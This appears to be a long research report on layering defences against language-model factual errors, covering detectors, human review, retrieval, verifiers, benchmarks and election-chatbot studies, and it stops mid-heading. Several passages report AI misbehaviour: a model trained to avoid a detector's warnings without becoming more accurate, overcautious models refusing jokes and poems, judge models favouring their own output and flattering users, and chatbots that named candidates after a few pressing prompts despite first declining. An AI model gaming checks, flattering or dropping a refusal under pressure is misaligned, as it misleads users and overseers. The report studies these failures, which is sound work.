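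The score is F1, which equals 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Precision is the share of flagged answers that are really flawed, and recall is the share of flawed answers that get flagged. A detector can score well below its average on some tasks. *Leveraging Low-Level Symbolic Competences for Unsupervised Grounding in Hallucination Detection* (2026) lists a research detector based on Llama 3 8B with an average F1 of 78.0 out of 100 over RAGTruth's three tasks. It scored 91.6 on its best task and 67.6 on its worst, where it missed about 40% of the flawed answers.

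F1 also depends on the share of flawed answers in the test. The verifier that catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of true claims would score 0.84 on a test where half the claims are false, slightly above Deepchecks' figure. If 5% were false, it would score 0.43, and at 1% only 0.14. AUROC, the other common score, doesn't depend on the error rate, so it can't show what share of warnings will be right.

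Independent tests of commercial hosted filters are hard to find, and Deepchecks tested its own product. A buyer can run a better test by having staff check a few hundred answers from its own system, including a sample that the filter passed, to find the errors it misses.

### People as the last check

Many deployers rely on a person to catch errors that the software misses, but scientific publishing shows that experts can also miss many errors of a kind they are not looking for. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses 100 invented citations in 53 papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Three to five expert reviewers had read each paper. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found nearly 300 papers with at least one nonexistent reference at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Reviewers mainly judge a paper's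 argument and rarely look up every reference. These figures do not give a miss rate, because nobody counted the invented citations that reviewers caught.

*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a controlled experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

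| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists often accepted the AI system's wrong suggestions. The system was simulated and was wrong unusually often, so the figures would not carry over directly to a clinic. But the radiologists had the mammogram in front of them each time and could have noticed the error without searching for other evidence.

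People also defer more when an answer is harder to check, according to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. It describes a simulated diagnosis study with 223 health professionals, in which wrong AI advice made them less accurate than they were without help. What reviewers see can reduce or increase this deference. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-generated answers using the full document, retrieved passages or an explanation written by a model. Passages and explanations both made them faster, but explanations made them trust the answers more and get worse at spotting wrong ones. A review screen should therefore show the relevant passage and leave out the model's explanation of its answer.

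Human review can work well when the reviewer already knows what the text should contain. *For the record* cites a study of medical notes produced by speech recognition, in which review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. A clinician who was in the room can tell that a drug name is wrong without looking it up. Omissions are harder to notice because nothing on the page looks wrong.

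Human reviewers also make errors. In *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, an AI system and hospital staff extracted data for quality reports and agreed 90% of the time. Staff mistakes caused 4 of the 10 disagreements. A deployer who treats every human verdict as correct will therefore underrate a good verifier.

Sending people only the doubtful cases saves effort if the system can tell which cases are doubtful. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (2025) reports that 76% of about 7,000 automated checks on 200 applications needed no human intervention. That would leave roughly eight checks per application for a person to review. But the 76% includes mistakes that an evaluator would recognise at once, such as a misplaced digit, and someone would still have to look at those to catch them.

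## Which improvements carry over to new questions

Developers usually test a method for reducing errors on questions much like those they built it with, and users then ask about other things. Suppose a fix works on the heating value of coke and a few thousand other short English questions about fuels. Whether it carries over depends on which of five things changes:

- the subject, for instance from fuels to drug doses
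- the answer format, from a single number to a page about blast furnaces
- the date of the facts, when an agency revises its table after the model's training
- the language
- the model, when the developer releases the next generation

No layer passes all five tests. In the table, "open" marks combinations without direct evidence.

| Method | New subject | New format | Newer facts | Another language | Next model |
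|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storing more facts | No | Partly (reversed questions are harder) | No | Open | Study texts carry over, but training starts again |
| Training to abstain | Yes, with needless refusals | Yes | Open | Open | Scoring rules carry over, "I don't know" labels don't |
| Retrieval | Where documents exist | Less well for long explanations | Yes, if documents are current | Open | Yes, but models search unequally well |
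| Repeated sampling | Yes, with a new cutoff | Yes, claim by claim | Open | Open | Yes |
| Probes | Often not | Often not | Open | Open | Only if the old model stays on as reader |
| Checking against sources | Where sources exist | Yes, but code is hard to split | Yes, if sources are current | Open | Yes, but verdicts vary by judge |

The language column is empty partly because TriviaQA, CRAG, PopQA and SimpleQA, which supply much of the evidence on training, are in English. In their survey *Large Language Models Hallucination*, Alansari and Luqman (2025) warn that detectors based on embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) can get worse in languages with few resources. For the other methods, we have to infer the effect of language from how they work. A fixed rule that compares an answer with "24.8" in a table would reject a correct German answer, because the number is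 written "24,8" in German. Retrieval may do better, since a model can read an English table and answer in German.

### New facts by training or by search

The best-known comparison of training and retrieval, *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2023), tested three models with 7 billion weights on events in the United States between August and November 2023, after their training data ended. GPT-4 wrote 910 multiple-choice questions from Wikipedia passages about these events, and people checked the questions. The researchers either gave a model the passages through a search or continued its training on them. In one version of the training, they added ten paraphrases of every passage.

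| Correct answers | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Orca 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.1% | 35.3% | 45.6% |
| Trained on the passages | 50.4% | 21.9% | 51.1% |
| Trained with paraphrases | 58.8% | 39.2% | 56.6% |
| Search, no extra training | 87.5% | 58.5% | 87.6% |
| Trained with paraphrases, plus search | 83.0% | 52.0% | 82.6% |

Search was clearly the better of the two layers, and combining them was worse than using search alone for all three models. The researchers also tested the models on exam subjects that pretraining had already covered, such as anatomy and prehistory. When the prompt contained no worked examples, search raised Mistral's score by 3 to 12.5 points on these subjects, compared with 39 points on the new events.

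The design favoured search, because every question came from a passage that the search could return. The training methods were also weak by today's standards. Llama 3.1 8B trained with Active Reading has since scored as well from memory as it does when given the right page. A developer can therefore train recent facts into a model, but has to retrain it whenever those facts change.

### Adding a checker to the comparison

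Fewer studies test a checking layer and another layer on the same questions, and those studies are narrower. In *VeriSim* (2026), a system for testing medical chatbots, a language model plays a patient with a given diagnosis. Without verification, it mentioned symptoms that did not belong to the diagnosis in 24.2% of its replies. Verification by prompt alone lowered this to 17.8%, and lookup in UMLS, a large database of medical terms, lowered it to 6.7%. The patients also seemed slightly less realistic, with their score falling from 4.18 to 4.05.

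Outside evidence thus accounts for 11 of the 17.5 points gained. But the diagnosis determines in advance which symptoms are allowed, so the verifier has an unusually clear standard, which few questions from real users provide.

*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) adds a repair step after a model has written an answer from documents. One version deletes unsupported claims, another can replace them with text from the source, and a third can rewrite them. Three language models judged whether the repaired answers still contained hallucinations. Rewriting reduced the hallucination rate by 28.4 percentage points with Qwen as the judge, 20.9 with Llama and 1.5 with Gemma.

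These verdicts are on the same repairs, so a deployer who saw only one of them could judge the step's value very differently. Gemma may have flagged few errors in the original answers, which would leave little to remove. All three judges found fewer hallucinations after deletion than after rewriting. But deletion also removes more correct information, because it discards the true half of a half-true sentence. Rewriting can change the subject, as when the system replaced a claim about a restaurant's ambiance with a sentence about the menu.

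*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) provides the most detailed comparison. It tested checkers on 1,119 references, some real and some with faults ranging from a wrong conference to a nonexistent paper. GPT-5.1 judged them from memory, with up to five database lookups per reference, or as the second stage after a program with fixed rules. The last two columns below apply the measured rates to a hypothetical batch of 1,000 references, 10 of them faulty.

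| Checker | Faulty references caught | Real references flagged | Correct warnings in the batch | False alarms in the batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 from memory | 83.7% | 41.1% | 8 | 407 |
| GPT-5.1 with lookups | 96.7% | 47.8% | 10 | 473 |
| Fixed rules, then GPT-5.1 | 97.4% | 3.9% | 10 | 39 |

Database lookups helped the model find more faults but also raised more false alarms, because the model tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match. The combined system also saves money, because its rules settle about 86% of references without the model. The system's false-alarm rate rose by only 2 points on a second set of references. However, Kim and colleagues treat its results as an upper bound because they developed the rules alongside the benchmark.

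Most of the language models also wrongly flagged papers as nonexistent when they were published after the models' training data ended. Reminding a model of its cutoff date reduced these errors, but mostly because the model then gave no verdict.

### Recall, search and supplied documents

Google's FACTS suite, introduced in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), lets developers check whether a model that is good at one kind of factual task is also good at others, because it puts the same 15 models through several tests. The recall test has 2,104 questions that have answers in Wikipedia and that five open models had all failed. The search test has 1,884 questions, and every model uses the same search engine. In the document test, models write long answers based on a supplied text, and an answer fails if it contains a single unsupported claim or avoids the request. A fourth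 test uses images.

| Accuracy | Recall | Search | Supplied documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 63.9% | 74.2% |
| o3 | 57.1% | 74.8% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% | 69.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.7% | 60.0% | 69.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.9% | 58.3% |

OpenAI's o3 was slightly better than GPT-5 at recall and a little worse at search, but it scored barely half as high as GPT-5 with supplied documents. GPT-5 mini was very poor at recall but better at search than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

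A rank correlation is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. Across all 15 models, the published scores give a correlation of 0.23 between recall and search, 0.28 between recall and supplied documents, and 0.04 between search and supplied documents. Taken at face value, a model's rank on one task barely predicts its rank on another.

Google's role in the test complicates this, because it built FACTS and also competes on it, and its subsidiary Kaggle runs the evaluations. Gemini 3 Pro came first overall, with an average of 68.8%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro came second. Gemini models also wrote or filtered many of the questions and graded the answers, although GPT-5 was a second judge for answers based on supplied documents. For the recall questions, Cheng's team compared Gemini's grades with those of a mixed panel that included o3 and Grok 4, and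 the ranking stayed the same.

The search scores are probably biased in the opposite direction. The team discarded every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching, and some that Gemini could answer with it. This is bound to lower Flash's score, and probably that of its sibling Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two models came last and third from last. Excluding them raises the correlation between search and supplied documents from 0.04 to 0.54, and the one between recall and search from 0.23 to 0.47, but lowers the one between recall and supplied documents to 0.18.

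With so few models, even 0.54 could be due to chance. It is safer to conclude that recall is a poor guide to how faithfully a model reports a document, and that the relation between searching and reading is unsettled. The models date from 2025, and the ranking has surely changed since. Still, a deployer whose product answers questions from contracts should not choose a model by its trivia score.

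### Detectors outside their training data

A probe, which uses a model's hidden states to classify answers as right or wrong, can learn incidental features of its training examples. If most of the wrong answers concern obscure people, the probe may learn to recognise obscure people instead of errors. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) therefore recommends training a detector on one dataset, testing it on another, and comparing it with a naive classifier that uses only such surface features.

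A detector can perform much worse on new questions even when the subject stays the same. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) trained detectors for BioMistral 7B, a medical model, on four question sets. One detector scored 0.954 on the machine-generated questions about research papers that it was trained on, but 0.499 and 0.474 on two sets of multiple-choice exam questions, about what guessing would achieve. All the questions are medical, so the change of format is a likely cause. The machine-generated set also seems easy, since a detector trained on one of the exams scored higher on that set (0.774) than on the exam itself (0.661).

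*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) found the same failure across subjects and warns against relying on one detector for every field. Some apparent failures, though, occur simply because the cutoff was tuned on a different subject. *HalluScan* (2026) tuned the cutoffs of six detection methods on one subject and applied them to others. Cutoffs tuned on subjects with many errors gave F1 scores of 0.82–0.85 on other such subjects but only 0.06 on commonsense questions.

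Only 5 of the 200 commonsense answers were hallucinations, compared with 186 of the 200 science answers. A detector that flagged every answer would get an F1 score of 0.96 on the science questions and 0.05 on the commonsense ones. The F1 scores therefore mostly reflect how common errors were, as *HalluScan* points out. Before giving up on a detector in a new subject, it is worth at least resetting its cutoff.

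Moving a probe to another model is harder. *CHORD* (2026) trained three kinds of probe on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Ministral 3 8B. The hidden states of these models are lists of the same length, so a probe trained on one can be run on the others. All three kinds worked well on the model they were trained on but dropped close to chance on the other two, evidently because each model arranges the numbers in its hidden states differently.

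In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), probes lost only about 0.02–0.04 of AUROC when the text came from a different model, which seems to contradict this. But these probes stayed attached to the model they were trained on, which processed the other model's text, whereas *CHORD* connected a probe to a new model's hidden states. When a better model comes out, a deployer can therefore keep the old model and its probe to check the new model's text, and pay to run both models.

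### What fades in the next generation

A new model may also no longer make the errors that a fix was designed to correct. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) used 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026 to repeat tests behind 50 widely cited findings. They fitted a trend to the size of each effect and called a finding expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remained. By September 2026, 22 findings had expired, 17 had weakened, 8 had persisted and 3 had grown stronger.

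In 2023, 55% of the works that ChatGPT cited in short literature reviews did not exist. When a later study used the same prompts, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely made up a reference, although some other recent models still do. In *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, a blog post about the study, Turner (2026) describes the leading models' rate of invented references as at or approaching zero.

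In HalluHard, by contrast, false references were common when models answered without search. HalluHard tested older models, but its task also differs. A model writing a literature review can choose to cite only famous papers, while half of HalluHard's research questions come from little-cited ones. Models may therefore still invent references on obscure topics, even though they have stopped doing so in literature reviews. Queen and Zou found that hallucinations in niche subjects and invented names of software packages had lessened but not disappeared.

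As invented references become rarer, a deployer's money may do more good in checking whether real sources support the claims.

Three effects grew stronger in newer models. One is a failure to pick random numbers evenly. The other two concern models as judges or raters, which now prefer their own output more strongly and adjust their praise more to what the user likes. A deployer who upgrades the writer and the verifier to the same new model may therefore get better answers but a less independent check. We can't tell from the trends which layer reduced the other weaknesses, because the developers changed pretraining, fine-tuning and much else between models.

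### Abstention and stored facts

Evidence from new subjects and formats mostly supports the common view that a model trained to abstain will also do so on new subjects, while a memorised fact helps only with questions about that fact. VeriFY's training examples all came from TriviaQA, but Altinisik and colleagues found fewer hallucinations on other question sets too. Chen and colleagues applied an all-or-nothing reward to chat prompts, which reduced errors in both biographies and short factual answers. Memorising new facts, by contrast, did not teach a model the other facts it lacked.

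FACTS also records how often each model declined to answer. The rank correlation between abstention rates on recall and search questions is 0.79, compared with 0.23 for accuracy. GPT-5 mini abstained on 68% of the recall questions and 23% of the search questions, while Gemini 3 Pro abstained on 1% and 4%. A model's readiness to abstain seems fairly stable, even when its accuracy changes a lot.

A model can carry the habit of abstaining over to new questions without the judgement of when to abstain. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 45% of the recall questions and still answered only 37% of the rest correctly. The Recall Rewrite model was so cautious that it refused to write jokes and poems. When only the habit carries over, the error rate on a new subject falls, but the user may still be worse off.

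For the next generation of models, the advantage partly reverses. Study texts about coke can be used to train any later model, as long as the facts still hold. "I don't know" labels mark the gaps in one model's knowledge, so a successor that knows more would learn from them to decline questions it could answer. VeriFY's examples already failed when the researchers moved them from one current model to another. A developer can more safely reuse a scoring rule for reinforcement learning, because the rule is applied to the new model's own attempts.

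### How far the documents reach

The corresponding claim about retrieval is that its improvements carry over to any subject with good documents, but not to other subjects. Much of the evidence fits this claim. Search helped most with questions about events after a model's training. Leading systems answer nearly all SimpleQA questions correctly, where one page often holds the answer, but they do much worse on HalluHard, which calls for longer explanations.

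Accuracy also depends on what a model does with the documents it retrieves. All the models in FACTS used the same search engine, yet their accuracy ranged from 60% to 84%. More searching did not explain the difference. Gemini 3 Pro came first with an average of 3.4 searches per question, while Grok 4 Fast averaged 4.7 and scored 67%. How well a model uses search results has to be tested again with every new model.

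The claim also overstates how well retrieval works where good documents are unavailable. Outdated documents can make a model's answers more out of date than its training data. In *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026), GPT-5.5 answered 92–100% of the questions in each field correctly on its own. When the researchers gave it outdated documents, it switched to the outdated answer on 74 of 83 medical questions and 12 of 46 legal ones.

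The rates for programming (2 of 18) and policy (2 of 15) are based on very few questions. None of these figures applies to ordinary searches, where a current document may appear next to the old one. But a hospital that leaves last year's dosing guide in its collection could get worse answers than one with no collection.

Ranking newer documents higher helps a little. For a 7-billion-weight Qwen model answering legal questions, it lowered the share of answers spoiled by outdated documents from 64% to 54% when the documents had correct dates, but only from 67% to 66% when the dates were missing.

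## How a fix in one layer can hide errors in another

When a fix fails to carry over to new questions, users start to see the errors it used to remove. Two products that seem equally accurate can differ greatly in how many of these errors there are. Suppose system A's model gets 4% of claims wrong and its verifier catches 75% of the errors, while system B's model gets 20% wrong and its verifier catches 95%. If both verifiers correct every error they catch and raise no false alarms, users of either system see errors in 1% of claims.

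| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before checking | 4% | 20% |
| Wrong after checking | 1% | 1% |
| Wrong if the verifier's catch rate drops by 10 points | 1.4% | 3% |
| Wrong if the verifier stops working | 4% | 20% |

Users can't tell the two systems apart when both verifiers are working. If each verifier is down 2% of the time and answers go out unchecked during those outages, the average error rate is 1.06% for A and 1.38% for B. Real outages can be much longer, as when Haque's retrieval system used up its search quota.

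If the verifiers delete errors instead of correcting them, system B's readers lose 19 of every 100 claims, while system A's readers lose 3.

### Why catch rates do not simply multiply

Suppose a model gets 20% of claims wrong without help, and retrieval removes 80% of those errors. The deployer has also tested a verifier on the model's unaided answers, and it caught 75% of the errors. Multiplying these figures gives an estimate that 20% × 0.2 × 0.25 = 1% of claims will still be wrong when they reach the reader.

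But the errors that remain after retrieval are the harder ones. Retrieval corrects those that a quick search can settle, such as a wrong heating value for coke, and leaves false premises, figures that depend on a footnote, and claims on which the available sources are wrong. A verifier is likely to have trouble with the same errors. The table splits the 20 errors in every 100 claims into easy and hard.

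| Errors per 100 claims | Easy | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made by the model alone | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Caught by the verifier without retrieval | 14 | 1 | 15 (75%) |
| Left after retrieval | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Caught by the verifier after retrieval | 0 | 1 | 1 (25%) |
| Delivered to the reader | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The deployer's test of the verifier was accurate, yet readers get three times as many errors as expected. Multiplying works only if each rate describes the errors that the previous layer left behind:

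- delivered error rate = model's error rate × share that survives retrieval × share of those that survive the verifier

With the right final figure, this gives 20% × 0.2 × 0.75 = 3%.

A bad web page can mislead both retrieval and later checking. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, Washington Post, 2026) analysed more than 3,000 guides that six chatbots wrote for addresses across the United States. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that did not exist. Such errors often came from inaccurate websites that appeared to be partly AI-written. A verifier that searched the web for the same claim could find the same sites and approve it. OpenAI and Anthropic both had partnerships to supply trusted election data, but these did not prevent significant errors.

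Layers can also make the same errors because their models learned similar things. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, combining a specialised grading model with an ordinary language model helped only slightly, and more expensive versions made errors in the same places. The results did not show whether the cause was shared training, an overly literal reading of the instructions or disagreement among the human raters.

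Dependence between layers can also help a deployer. A rule that checks units and dates against the source is designed for mistakes that retrieval tends to leave. If it caught all four remaining errors in the example, the delivered error rate would be zero.

### What search, filters and refusals can conceal

Search can make a model with poor recall look well informed. GPT-5 mini, for example, did far better on the FACTS search questions than on the recall questions. Someone who always used it with search turned on would have no reason to suspect its poor recall until it answered without searching.

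Models sometimes answer from memory even when they can search. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave two models with web search more than 600 prompts about the US midterm elections. Claude Opus 4.7 searched on 92% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 95%, so they answered roughly 50 and 30 prompts, respectively, without searching. Anthropic concluded that users consistently got up-to-date information, but the test measured only whether the models searched, not how accurate their answers were or how many of the skipped searches mattered.

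A few skipped searches can account for many of a model's errors. If a model searches on 92% of questions and is wrong on 5% of those, but is wrong on 40% of the questions where it doesn't search, its overall error rate is 7.8%. The 8% of questions without a search produce 41% of the wrong answers.

A filter can hide the fact that a model is getting worse. Suppose an update doubles the error rate of system A's model from 4% to 8%, while its verifier still catches 75% of the errors. The delivered error rate rises from 1% to 2%. Staff who check 500 delivered claims before the update and 500 after it would expect to find about 5 errors and then about 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the same number of unfiltered claims, they would expect about 20 and then 40, which is much less likely to be due to chance. If the deployer keeps tightening the filter to hold the delivered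 rate at 1%, even that rise disappears, and the only sign of the model's decline is that the product answers fewer questions.

If a developer trains a model to avoid an error detector's warnings, the model can learn to do so without becoming more accurate, so a drop in warnings no longer shows that the model is making fewer errors.

Abstention can hide facts that a system is able to give. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026), a report by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, covers seven chatbots and AI search products. The researchers asked four of their questions in both Spanish and English for races in Arizona, Nevada and Texas. For voting questions, 32% of the Spanish responses were a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. If each Spanish response has an English counterpart,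 at least 18% of the pairs had an answer in English but none in Spanish.

Some of those English answers may have been wrong, and a technical error is not an abstention, so the gap is only a rough measure of how many facts were withheld. But anyone who counted only false statements would miss the problem, and might even rate the Spanish service as safer.

### The voting test and the missing safeguards

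The same project also measured wrong answers. Its researchers, from the firm Dewey Square Group, copied questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions and collected about 152,000 answers on 63 close races. In a sample from October 2026, 13.9% of the answers on voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained an error that could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. On voting questions, Claude gave a wrong or outdated answer one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one time in four, and ChatGPT one time in ten.

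McQue covered the findings for NPR on 2 November in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarizes the NPR story, reports that one of Claude's errors was to give registration deadlines in a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers had done part of the work through its API, the interface developers use to build products on a model. The nonprofit responded that it had checked Claude's API answers against its web answers internally and found them comparable.

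If the safeguards were inactive, the one-in-three figure partly reflects their absence. It would overstate the risk to people using Claude's own website but still be relevant to deployers who build on the API and may have to add safeguards themselves. If the web answers really were comparable, the website's extra layers did little to correct Claude's text.

The two statements could both be true. Anthropic says its website shows a banner directing people with voting questions to TurboVote, a nonpartisan source. A voter could get the right deadline from TurboVote even if Claude's answer was wrong, and comparing only the answers would not show this. A lack of web search is a less likely explanation for the errors in general, because the answers in the full collection average about ten citations each, although that average doesn't show how often Claude searched. Settling the question would require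 measuring Claude's error rates on the same questions with each safeguard on and off.

*Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported in September on a study that found nearly a third of chatbots' voting answers incomplete or outdated. The lower figure in October doesn't show that the chatbots had improved, because this study also counted incomplete answers.

Bot Mutiny describes a test in which NPR reporters asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All five declined at first, but after two or three prompts, often including a claim that the user was in a hurry, every chatbot except Gemini listed candidates for a liberal voter and for a conservative one. A test that stopped after the first reply would have missed this and recorded a 100% refusal rate. The lists concerned advice more than facts, but a model that declines to state an uncertain fact could also end up stating it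 after a few more prompts.

### Whether readers notice

A deployer might expect users to complain when a layer fails. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people notice a bad assistant. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. Some assistants always argued for the right answer, and others always argued for the wrong one.

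When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the researchers concluded that the two assistants were equally persuasive. The questions were deliberately hard (a trial group got 47% right, slightly worse than guessing), and the assistants were told to persuade, so ordinary errors may have a different effect. But a person who asks a chatbot for a registration deadline also gets no feedback, at least until the deadline has passed.

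Citations let people check an answer for themselves, but people rarely do. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rated how much they trusted each answer. They checked a citation for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, about 10%. They trusted answers with citations more, even when the researchers had taken the links at random from other people's questions, although random links raised trust less than relevant ones. One citation raised trust about as much as five.

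People had less trust in the answers they checked than in the others. This could mean that the links disappointed them or that they checked answers they already doubted.

Surveys suggest that people check more often. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, report that about 75% of the Americans who answered a question about checking said they checked at least some of the time. The two findings are compatible, because a person who checks one answer in ten can truthfully say they check some of the time. In Ding's experiment, 42% of the people who saw citations checked at least one.

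Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran an experiment with 4,927 American adults. Reference links raised trust equally whether they were valid or invented. Participants who saw links also clicked more and spent longer on the results, so links can encourage checking while also making false answers more believable. Some of the extra clicking may have happened because there was more to click on.

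Coloured highlighting that showed how confident the model was lowered trust, even when some of the highlighting marked high confidence. People also clicked less and spent less time on the results, so their lower trust did not lead them to check more.

General warnings that errors are possible appear to help less. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed studies of how people use AI advice and found that these warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one experiment, telling medical students that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how far they followed its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail looked more promising, because they helped people find errors in three kinds of task. A voting chatbot might therefore help users more by warning that it often gives last year's deadlines than by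 saying that it can be wrong.

The same review found that people relied less on wrong answers when the answers had citations or visible inconsistencies. This needn't conflict with Li and Aral's result, since a link can raise trust on average and still help the few people who open it. *To Believe or Not To Believe* reports preliminary evidence that a model's explanations create more misplaced trust when the answers are complex.

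In *Catch Me if You Search* (2025), showing search results beside a model's answers helped people detect hallucinations, but they rated the model lower. A deployer who chose a design by user satisfaction would therefore leave out the search results, and users would miss more errors.

### Does it matter if the final answer is right?

Layered defence is normal engineering practice. An airliner has two engines because either one can fail, and passengers care more about arriving than about which engine did more of the work. Similarly, a user of system B gets a 1% error rate and has no obvious reason to care that the model's own error rate is 20%.

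This is a good argument for using layers, and sometimes for leaving a weak one alone. If system B's verifier caught only 90% of errors, the delivered error rate would be 2%. Raising the catch rate to 95% would halve that, and so would halving the model's errors. The deployer should choose whichever costs less. For a company that buys its model from someone else, improving the verifier will usually cost less.

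The comparison with twin-engine planes supports using several layers only if someone tests each layer separately and looks for causes that could make them fail together. Airlines inspect both engines because a plane that is flying on one without anyone knowing has already lost its backup. A second engine also gives much less protection if the same contaminated fuel can stop both. Similarly, a verifier gives much less protection against a search engine's errors if both rely on the same bad website.

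Hidden errors also matter less when answers cannot bypass the layer. System B could withhold every answer while its verifier is down, so that an outage makes it answer fewer questions but leaves its error rate unchanged. The 20% would then rarely reach its users, though it would still reach users of any other product that used the same model without an equally good verifier.

### Measuring what each layer leaves behind

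The most direct test is to run the same questions with each layer on and off. For the model in the earlier example, and a verifier with its own access to evidence, the results would be:

| Retrieval | Verifier | Wrong claims |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 20% |
| On | Off | 4% |
| Off | On | 5% |
| On | On | 3% |

Retrieval alone leaves a fifth of the errors, and the verifier alone leaves a quarter. If they missed errors independently, together they would leave a twentieth of the errors, for an error rate of 1%. The measured rate is 3%, so they miss many of the same errors.

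The table also shows why testing the verifier only in normal operation could lead someone to remove a valuable backup. When retrieval works, the verifier lowers the error rate only from 4% to 3%, so it may look like a waste of money. When retrieval fails, the verifier keeps the rate at 5% instead of 20%.

A developer can turn retrieval, self-checking and external verification on or off separately, which makes eight combinations. The developer can't switch off pretraining, but can test an earlier version of the model to see what later training changed.

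Some tests already compare a model's results with and without one of these layers. Fan and colleagues ran two models with and without search in HalluHard. Lane (2026), in *What Three Models Say About Twenty-Two API Providers*, asked Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini the same yes-or-no questions about 22 companies, with and without search, and checked the answers against the companies' own published files. Anthropic used a similar comparison for misuse, testing whether its models could run a political influence campaign by themselves. With safeguards and training in place, its latest models refused nearly every task, but with the safeguards removed, two of them completed more than half. A developer could test for factual errors in the same way.

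Testing with layers turned off covers only the questions in the test set. To track errors in real use, a deployer can save each draft before the filter changes it, along with the filter's verdict and the versions of the model and the filter. Grading a random sample of these drafts every month shows whether the model is getting worse, even if the error rate in delivered answers holds steady.

The deployer also needs to check a sample of what the filter passed. Suppose a verifier processes 10,000 claims and staff confirm that 300 of those it flagged are wrong. That figure doesn't show how good the verifier is, since it could have missed 10 errors or 1,000. If staff then check 500 of the roughly 9,700 claims that passed and find 5 errors, about 97 errors probably got through in total. The verifier's catch rate is then about 300 ÷ 397, or 76%, and the model's own error rate is about 4%. (This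 leaves out false alarms, which would make the number of passed claims a little smaller.)

With only five errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 90%. HalluHard's annotators needed five minutes per claim. At that rate, checking 500 claims takes about 42 hours, and halving the uncertainty takes roughly four times as long. A deployer with less time could concentrate on the claims that would do the most harm if wrong, such as doses and deadlines, as long as it doesn't treat the error rate for those claims as the rate for the whole product.

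Declined questions need a sample too, and here staff can ask the model for its best guess, as Chen and colleagues did.

Outsiders can do only part of this, because most chatbots don't let users switch off a filter. But they can ask the same questions through a model's API and its website on the same day, record whether each answer involved a search, and publish both error rates. For the voting test, comparing the two rates would show whether the safeguards on Claude's website made a difference.

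## Who is responsible for each layer, and what that rewards

Few customers can switch a model's layers on and off, so many compare models by benchmark scores. Developers want to score well, so the people who write the scoring rules have some influence over which errors developers fix.

### How accuracy scores punish caution

Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on the short factual questions in SimpleQA. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5 mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. Ranking the two by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it gave almost four times as many wrong answers. GPT-5 mini scored lower because it abstained more often. When the prompt told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5 mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%.

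*Why language models hallucinate* (OpenAI, 2025) examined ten benchmarks from four influential leaderboards. Nine gave essentially no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades replies to real users' requests on a 10-point scale. Its instructions seem to give an abstention 3 or 4 points and a fair answer with factual errors 5 or 6. The paper argues that scoreboards like these motivate developers to build models that guess.

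### The same fix under two scoring rules

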